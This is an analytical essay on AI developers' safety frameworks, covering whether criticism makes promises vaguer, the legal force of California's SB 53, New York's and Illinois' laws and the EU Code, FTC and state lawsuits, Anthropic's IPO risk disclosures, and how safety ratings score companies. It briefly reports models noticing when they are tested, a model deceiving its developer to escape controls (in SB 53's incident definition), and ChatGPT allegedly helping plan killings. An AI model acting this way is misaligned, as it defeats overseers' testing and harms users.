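If blame for broken safety promises had caused the decline, the most blamed companies should have lost the most points. Anthropic had already faced complaints about pushing the frontier and about its promise to define ASL-4, but it lost only five points, even though it had not submitted a report. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points that the six companies lost, and neither has been the main target of that blame. This test is weak because most of the index covers data, computing power and the use of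 models, and very little covers promises. The scores also predate the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is some evidence against the idea that criticism silences companies. The first edition was itself a public criticism, since the best company scored 54 and newspapers covered the results. Seven months later, every previously scored company published something new, and companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The researchers had also asked them for reports this time, so the low scores may not fully explain the new disclosures. But this kind of ranking gives a company zero if it discloses nothing, so it penalizes silence, as in the earlier example.

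Such a ranking seems to lose its effect before companies become very open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers concluded from this spread that openness depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide pressures. They did not test whether criticism had any effect.

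Late and missing documents are another possible sign that criticism makes developers publish less, but a weak one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was slow to publish one for Gemini 2.5. Neither looks like an attempt to avoid criticism, because both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on their models, which made withholding a report riskier than publishing it. Google's delay led 60 lawmakers to complain. A company in a hurry, or one that wanted to hide technical details from rivals, would have behaved the same way.

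### Are their promises getting vaguer?

The example with three promises is a reason to look at wording, where the evidence fits the theory rather better. Anthropic now describes its plans more cautiously. Its safety Roadmap contains goals where the old policy contained commitments. It says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations where it once said it would pause. In November it announced that it would "experiment" with a 14-day wait before using new models for research, wording that leaves it free to stop. Over the same months it published more than ever about the risks of its models. It has moved from promises about the future to reports on the present, which mostly don't commit it to anything it could later break.

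Anthropic softened its wording in version 3.0, so the backlash against that version cannot have caused the change. Earlier criticism might have contributed, but the company gave other reasons. OpenAI has not softened its wording in the same way, even though its critics are at least as fierce. It left the promise to halt development in its framework and then placed a model at the level where the promise applies.

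Karnofsky made the most direct statement from an insider in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the fear of admitting mistakes already applies "somewhat" to policies like Anthropic's, and that he would have pushed for a very different, "far less ambitious" first design if he had thought people would treat later changes as dishonourable.

Karnofsky's statement is evidence that at least one influential person would respond to criticism as the theory predicts. But it is hypothetical, he made it while defending a change he had led, and it is in his interest for critics to believe that their criticism backfires. He also says he wants fewer firm promises because they have turned out to be harder to design well than he expected, so he might have become less ambitious even if everyone had praised each revision.

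Critics can also reply that Anthropic invited this criticism. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that employees had almost always contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about the frontier, and had told him that he should "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable" to it. If so, the company earned extra credit for its promise by inviting people to penalise it later. In the first example, a developer that wants the credit of 10 without risking the penalty f is asking for the same terms as the careless developer. Karnofsky does not seem to have talked this way, and the same critic described his comments as reasonable and consistent, so his complaint about the backlash is fairer than it would be from some of his colleagues.

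### Other reasons to say less

Even if promises are becoming rarer or vaguer, developers have several reasons to say less that have nothing to do with being called hypocrites.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its own retreat. A company that fears falling behind would drop a burdensome promise even if no one criticized it. Competition can also delay documents, because the people who write a system card are often needed for the next release.

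A company that wants to keep its methods secret will say little about data and computing power, two of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found developers most opaque. Lawyers also have reasons to discourage detail. After Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, they are unlikely to want developers to publish lists of training data. A precise safety promise can also become evidence in court if the company breaks it.

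These causes should leave somewhat different traces:

| Cause | What a developer should stop publishing first | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for broken promises | Bold, checkable promises, mainly at companies that critics have attacked | Anthropic has softened its wording, but OpenAI has kept its promise to halt |
| Competition | Promises that would slow it down, whether or not anyone has criticised it | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and named rivals as the reason |
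| Secrecy | Technical details that would help rivals | Most developers say little about data and computing power, as they did in 2023 |
| Legal advice | Statements that a plaintiff could quote | Developers say little about training data, but secrecy would explain this too |

The pattern fits competition and secrecy best, but criticism may have added to their effect. A company that is already wondering whether a promise will slow it down has one more reason not to publish it if it expects to be criticized for changing its mind later.

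No published study seems to have isolated the effect of criticism on what AI developers say, and doing so would be hard. Carlos and Lewis could compare many firms that held the same certificate over 16 years, some with a recent scandal and some without. Only about a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, most of these are less than two years old, and critics tend to attack a company just when it is changing its policy for other reasons. A promise that a company decided not to make also leaves no public record, so the strongest evidence would be drafts in which someone removed a deadline or changed "will" to "aim to" and explained why.

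On current evidence, criticism has probably made some promises more cautious, but it probably doesn't explain much of the decline in transparency. The environmental studies show that fear of looking hypocritical can keep a company from reporting good news, but they also describe industries that published more after a scandal. Karnofsky's remark suggests that the fear exists inside at least one AI developer. Nobody has yet produced an example of a specific safety promise that a developer was ready to publish but withheld because of how critics had treated the previous one.

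## What changes when the law requires a published framework?

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can no longer avoid criticism by publishing nothing. Older consumer protection and securities laws don't require a framework, but they punish companies for false or misleading statements, so a company can reduce its exposure to them by saying less. A developer that must publish a framework under SB 53 can only choose how much to commit to in it.

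### When a safety claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a developer advertises that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, but the model often helps, the developer may be liable.

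Promises are harder to challenge as deceptive. A developer that sincerely promises to halt development at some threshold and later changes its mind did not lie when it made the promise. The promise is deceptive if the developer never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it.

Privacy policies are the closest precedent. Since about 2000, the FTC has sued companies for breaking the privacy promises on their websites, including promises that no law required. A first case usually ends with an order to change the company's practices, and the large penalties come if the company violates that order, as when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. A safety framework would make a weaker case. Few people read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before they subscribe to Claude, so the FTC might struggle to show that a broken promise in it had misled consumers.

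The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. A company can be liable for an unfair practice even if it has made no claims, so staying silent does not fully protect it.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry concerned alleged "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers. Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands included requests about security incidents, safeguards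 and privacy policies, and for marketing materials, according to one unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

The inquiry therefore probably covers safety claims, since the FTC would have little use for marketing materials except to compare them with what the companies did. The agency has confirmed only that it is looking for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Nothing public shows that it is examining the companies' safety frameworks. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

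Several states have gone further and sued. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October. They cite reports of cybersecurity incidents and want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* adds that Arkansas wants to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models until it has more safeguards. Six of the eight had already signed an August letter from the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), which accused OpenAI of unleashing an experimental model without reasonable controls.

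OpenAI has defended its safeguards, and courts have yet to test these allegations. Most concern what the company told parents and other users about a chatbot, and very little of that appears in a safety framework. A lawyer who reads the complaints would probably advise a developer to avoid the word "safe" in advertising, but might worry less about a frank system card, because a company that has published its model's failures is harder to accuse of hiding them. However, plaintiffs can also quote the card to show that the company knew about a danger.

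### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It now also has to worry about investors, who can sue over misleading statements and afford lawyers who specialise in finding them.

The rules are strictest for the registration statement, the filing in which a company first offers its shares to the public. People who bought the shares can sue over an important false statement or omission in it without proving that the company intended to deceive them. A company therefore has good reason to list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The statement has 335 pages, 93 of which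 describe risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic was much less reassuring in this filing than developers usually are in their safety frameworks. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards are adequate. Its classifiers and monitoring might become outdated, or someone might bypass or accidentally disable them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

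Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote an earlier draft in which Anthropic also admitted that its models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company said the returns on its safety spending were unclear and did not disclose the amount. It also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with its call for everyone to slow down.

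All of this is useful to readers, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and that, together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This matters because the trust's power to demand an outside review is one of the few external checks on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

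A risk warning can also mislead investors if the event has already happened, and American courts have allowed lawsuits against companies over such warnings. Securities law therefore gives a listed developer a reason to disclose that its model has broken into another firm's systems, since writing only that this "could" happen would risk a lawsuit. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's filing reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets.

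Securities law gives more protection to statements about the future. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors cannot win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast or a plan, if the company labelled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what might make it wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the person who made the statement knew it was false. The Act does not protect statements made in an initial public offering, although courts have a similar rule of their own that may help the company there. The Act also does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's market regulator, from suing.

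Amodei's announcement of 30 November contains both kinds of statement. His promise to extend the six-week training delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January is a plan. Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied, so an investor would more or less have to prove that Amodei never meant it. The company also claimed to have fixed more than 18,000 security problems, which is a claim about the past and so is not protected by the 1995 law. A developer that wants to limit its liability will therefore take more care when stating facts than when stating intentions. This is slightly unfortunate for readers of safety commitments, who most want to rely on statements about what a company will do.

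Securities law also protects investors, who may profit from a broken safety promise. They can generally recover damages only if they have lost money. If a developer skips a safeguard and gains a lead over its rivals, its shares may rise, and its shareholders have no loss to sue over unless the breach becomes public and the price falls.

Listing its shares does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from speaking publicly so far. Amodei's announcement came 11 days after the shares began trading and gave a minimum length for the delay, which outsiders can partly check. One announcement is weak evidence, and the company may become more cautious after its first shareholder lawsuit.

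### The laws that require a framework

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside testing and the company's own use of its models. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

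The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes a company's own promises enforceable, but SB 53 leaves the content of those promises almost entirely to the company. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, and the law sets no capability threshold or minimum safeguard. A developer could therefore meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside testing by writing "we will consider outside testing where appropriate."

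The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shares much of its text with California's law, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. The act also creates an office to administer it, funded by developers, and developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office. The office might use the words "in detail" to reject a vague framework. California's law gives officials less basis for doing so.

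Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That article and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both describe the law as closely modelled on the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent third-party audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step further. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They cover compliance, so an auditor may be able to report that a company ignored its framework but not that the framework was too weak.

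The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever they have promised. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice in 2025 that gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a framework, follow it and send the full text to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which the American laws don't require.

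| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office sees all of it, the public at most a summary |
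| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| How can it change the text? | At will, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | The same | At will, if it sends the new text and its reasons to the AI Office within five business days |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
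| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $1.05 billion, which is 3% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the year to September. California's fine would hardly change the calculation in the earlier example of a developer that could gain 20 or 100 by breaking a promise.

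SB 53 may do more by making breaches easier to discover. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who sees the company ignore its framework can now report a violation of the law, not just a broken promise. If more breaches are discovered, the company also loses more staff, customers and goodwill.

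SB 53's rule on amendments is weak because it gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new text and its reasons. A developer that wants to train a model its framework forbids could change the framework, begin training the next day and publish the change four weeks later. An attorney general could argue that the developer had to follow the version on its website until then, but SB 53 does not clearly require this. Making developers wait 30 days before a change takes effect would protect the promise better, because some of the temptation to break a promise disappears with time.

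The reporting rules also have a large gap. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of 2026, may not have met that definition. In October, the federal government's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all developers must report incidents immediately, according to Curi.

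### When does a broken promise become unlawful?

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If eight months passed without one, whether Anthropic had broken the law would depend on what it intended, what it said afterwards and which document contains the promise.

| What Anthropic did | Consumer and securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
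| Changed the interval to a year before the six months were up | Lawful | Lawful if it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| Meant to publish a report but missed the date | Probably lawful, because the promise was honest | A violation if the promise is part of the framework that the law requires |
| Never meant to publish one | Unlawful if the promise mattered to consumers or investors | Probably a violation, as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk |
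| Missed the date, then claimed to have published every report on time | Unlawful if the claim mattered to consumers or investors | A violation, unless the claim was made reasonably and in good faith |

The second row shows what SB 53 adds. A company can now be fined for failing to keep a promise it made honestly, but only if the promise is in the framework the law requires. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could argue that only the compliance framework has legal force, and that its promise to publish Risk Reports is still voluntary unless that framework repeats it.

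California's attorney general could reasonably argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework under SB 53, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy looks very much like that. A court may have to decide. The ban on misleading statements is simpler because it covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk in any document.

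The law is also easiest to enforce against precise promises. An attorney general could easily prove that a developer had missed a Risk Report, but would find it very difficult to show that OpenAI had broken its promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even though that promise matters far more for safety. In the earlier example of a developer choosing among three promises, SB 53 removes silence as an option and raises the penalty for falling short, which makes the vaguest promise more attractive.

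### How developers have responded

Clear evidence shows that developers write separate documents for the law and for their own ambitions. Anthropic has two frameworks, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Using separate documents can be a way to prevent an attorney general from enforcing promises, but it can also preserve ambitious goals. The Responsible Scaling Policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's lawyers might have deleted these recommendations if the law had required the company to comply with the entire policy.

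Developers also have an innocent reason to write a second document, since the law and their own frameworks cover different dangers. SB 53, for example, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's for severe harm.

The law can require a company to address risks that it chose to leave out of its voluntary framework. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so Anthropic's compliance framework must address them, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The European Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, which is probably why OpenAI covers it in the Frontier Governance Framework but not in the Preparedness Framework.

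It is less clear whether these laws have made developers promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but Karnofsky had begun arguing for that change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. OpenAI still promises to halt development, a commitment it might have softened if its lawyers had been very worried.

Privacy policies suggest how required safety frameworks could develop over time. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Almost every large site now has one, but most are long, cautious and not very candid, with many statements about what the company "may" do. Safety frameworks have far fewer readers, but those readers are more expert, and journalists notice when a sentence changes.

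The Illinois audits could make the wording of frameworks more definite or vaguer. An auditor cannot easily check a company against the phrase "where appropriate" and might ask for something more definite. But a company that pays for the audit might prefer to write a framework vague enough that it is certain to pass. The White House Accord also calls for an outside assessment of a company's controls, so it could affect the wording in the same two ways.

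Another Illinois bill would give developers a much larger reward for publishing. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Few developers would choose not to publish under such a law, but they would have little reason to make the protocol strict, since a weak one would give them the same protection.

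Enforcement so far offers little evidence of how courts will treat frameworks. The nine states that sued OpenAI between June and October did so under consumer-protection law, and they do not include California, New York or Illinois, which have framework laws. California, the only one of those three whose law is already in force, sued OpenAI over its safety record in November. But a state can challenge a company's general record without proving that it departed from its own framework, so even that case may not settle what "comply with" means.

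### Did voluntary promises help to produce these laws?

California's legislators openly drew on what companies were already doing. They wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators used almost the same words. This supports the hope that voluntary policies would let companies test rules that governments could later adopt.

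Critics can point to the stricter bills that these laws replaced. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 followed a year later without either provision. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky models in 2025, but an amendment later replaced it with California's text. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

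The voluntary frameworks did not stop legislators from voting for stricter rules, but they did give governors who disliked those bills something milder to sign. Without that alternative, the governors might have signed a stricter law or no law at all, and the veto of SB 1047 makes no law seem at least as likely. Illinois has since restored the audits, which suggests that a mild law does not always prevent a stricter one.

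Amodei now wants to go further than any of these states. In his November essay, he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to KTVU. That would make something close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February a legal duty for every developer. Anthropic gave it up mainly because a company that paused alone would fall behind, but this objection is much weaker against a rule that also binds its rivals.

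## How should outsiders respond when a promise is vague, changed or broken?

A fine of $1 million means little to a company of Anthropic's size, so most of the penalty for breaking a safety promise still comes from outsiders. Journalists decide whether a revised policy is news, customers decide whether to renew a contract, and governments decide which companies to consult and buy from. All of them need a way to compare developers. There are three published ratings, but they differ in what they count and how they treat companies that have promised nothing.

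### What the ratings count

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the broadest rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They used written descriptions of each grade but weighted the indicators as they liked. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. For example, a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

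SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the text of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary approach, and "we may" earns less than "we will". The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51%. These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

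Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said he had listed actions developers should take and evaluated the companies against the list. He replaced the scorecard in May 2025 and stopped maintaining the site that September. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

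The table gives the results for the largest developers. The last column shows scores for two of the categories in Stein-Perlman (2025), sharing information about risks and planning for dangerous capabilities that might appear soon.

| Company | Published a framework? | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, sharing / planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B− | 34% | 35% / 14% |
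| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | 33% | 32% / 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 20% | 13% / 26% |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C− | 21% | 0% / 0% |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | 16% | 28% / 0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not rated | Not rated | 18% | 0% / 1% |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− | Not scored | Not in these results |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | Not scored | Not in these results |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | Not scored | 0% / 0% |
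| Mistral | No | F | F | Not scored | Not in these results |

SaferAI also scored G42 (24%), Amazon (18%), Nvidia (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

### What a silent company scores

SaferAI leaves companies that published no framework out of its results. Stelling and colleagues name six such companies in a footnote, including Mistral, all of which had promised at Seoul to publish one. Cohere therefore has the lowest score, 8%, although Mistral would have scored zero on every criterion. A reader who sees only the scores might think Cohere had done worse than a company that published nothing.

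In the two AI Lab Watch categories, DeepSeek scored zero for its silence, and Meta also scored zero even though it had a framework. This scoring is harsher on vague documents than SaferAI's approach, since a company gets no credit just for publishing.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks evidently do not measure how well a company keeps its promises. The institute tells its experts that an F means "no credible framework". DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu, and broke its promise to publish a safety framework. DeepSeek got the lower grade even though it never signed them.

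xAI has a framework, but its overall score is below those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. This is not a penalty for making promises. The experts failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors, while the two Chinese companies each got a C− in that area. Judging by the letter grades, xAI would probably have finished slightly ahead of both without it.

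None of the three ratings deducts a fixed amount for a broken promise. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so the promise still counts in xAI's favour. One expert on the index's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic kept its C+ from December and got the highest grade of any company for its framework. At least in this index, a company can make an ambitious promise and withdraw it without being graded below rivals that never made one.

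Journalists may be less forgiving. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was about the four companies that had weakened promises to pause, which also had the best grades. Axios reported the three failing grades further down in the article.

### How the choice of score changes the order

What a rating counts can greatly affect how developers score, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every developer should have the same ten safeguards. A silent developer has promised none and has one. A modest developer has promised three and has all three. An ambitious developer has promised eight and has five. A rating might deduct a point for each broken promise, award a point for each safeguard in place, or do both.

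| Developer | Broken promises only | Safety practice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 (joint first) | 1 (third) | 1 (third) |
| Modest | 0 (joint first) | 3 (second) | 3 (first) |
| Ambitious, partly failed | −3 (third) | 5 (first) | 2 (second) |

If a rating counts only broken promises, the silent developer ties with the modest one, and the developer with the most safeguards comes last. Rating developers only on what they do avoids this, but then the ambitious developer can mislead people about three safeguards without lowering its rating.

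A combined rating depends on how many points it deducts for each broken promise. If the deduction is less than two-thirds of a point, the ambitious developer ranks first. If it is more than one and a third points, the ambitious developer ranks below the silent one, despite having five times as many safeguards. Anyone who publishes a combined score should therefore state the deduction and show how changing it affects the ranking. Publishing separate scores for practice and for broken promises would be better still, because readers could then choose their own weighting.

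### Should silence count as a failure?

Critics who score silence as a failure remove the advantage a company gains by promising nothing, as the earlier model of penalties and silence showed. There is some evidence that companies respond to such scoring. Five leading companies answered the institute's survey in winter 2025, which Cumming (2025) called a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Nobody outside xAI knows whether its poor grades were the reason.

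The main danger of a rating that gives a zero for silence is that a company can avoid the zero by publishing promises that commit it to little. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may be able to learn from these companies, but also that companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out. A rating that penalises silence should therefore give very little credit for vague text, and score what a company does separately from what it has promised.

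A developer's silence also means different things in different countries. Chinese developers often follow draft laws and government standards before these take effect, so their lack of voluntary promises may partly reflect how their government regulates them. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts background on Chinese rules for this reason. Regulatory differences don't excuse Mistral's silence, because it promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

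Journalists can easily follow this rule. When they report that a company has weakened a promise, they can add a sentence naming the rivals that never made one.

### Open revision and concealment

It seems right to blame a company more for hiding a change to a promise than for making the change openly, because hiding it denies people the chance to object or to stop relying on the promise.

xAI's framework shows how easily outsiders can miss a change. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI could fairly say that they had only ever been a draft, but a company whose model has just passed a threshold should explain why it has removed the threshold. Anthropic's rewrite in 2026 was a bigger retreat, but the company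 published its reasons at length, as Stelling and colleagues noted.

If critics forgave any open revision that came with a good explanation, a company could escape any promise by providing one, and large companies employ people who are skilled at writing them. The developer in the earlier example could amend its promise with little consequence, so the promise never held when the developer was tempted to break it. Forgiving revisions would reduce the consequences of amending a promise even further.

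Critics can treat dishonesty and harm as separate complaints. A company that revises a promise openly has a good answer to the accusation that it deceived people. But its openness doesn't help those who had already relied on the promise, and the change may have increased the risk that the old rule was meant to reduce, so the company should still expect criticism for both.

Developers could also say in advance what would justify loosening a rule. Suppose Anthropic had written in 2023 that it would drop its promise to pause if no major rival made a similar one within two years. People would have relied on the promise less, and dropping it for that reason would have been consistent with its terms. No company can foresee every good reason for a change, but outsiders could reasonably be more suspicious of reasons it had not listed.

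Critics also need to notice less publicized revisions. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's framework limited deployment to models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below. The other three companies' changes seem to have attracted much less anger than Anthropic's.

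### Notice, reasons and old versions

The American framework laws let a developer give its reasons up to 30 days after changing a rule. Outsiders could ask developers to give notice and reasons before a change, so that employees and officials could object while the old rule still applied.

Even without legislation, a bank that builds its services on a developer's models could require the developer, by contract, to give it 30 days' notice before loosening any published safeguard, and to let it then leave without paying a penalty. Other large customers, such as government departments, could do the same. These terms would give developers a financial reason to keep their promises, although many customers would probably prefer to negotiate a lower price.

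However, advance notice could reveal to attackers which defence a company is about to remove, or to rivals that a powerful new model is nearly ready. It could also delay the replacement of a safeguard that has stopped working. The notice period should therefore apply only when a company loosens a rule, and the company should be able to skip it in an emergency if it immediately tells a regulator or an outside evaluator. A company can also easily invent reasons for a change, so its reasons are more useful if it says what evidence would show that it was wrong and someone can check a year later.

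Keeping old versions public takes a company almost no effort. Readers can then see what changed without relying on a watchdog to have saved a copy, which matters when promises disappear from a website, as some of Anthropic's White House commitments did in 2025. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to publish a log of changes with a justification for each, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

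An archive of policy changes gives critics more to use against a company that publishes detailed rules and revises them often than against one that published a single vague page in 2025 and never changed it. Researchers who use such archives should assess whether each change strengthened or weakened the rule and how much it mattered, since simply counting changes would penalise the companies that publish the most detail.

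### Checking the claims

All three ratings depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. Stein-Perlman argues in a post on *AI Lab Watch* that "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims", so a rating that gives credit for publishing test results may reward companies for weak evidence.

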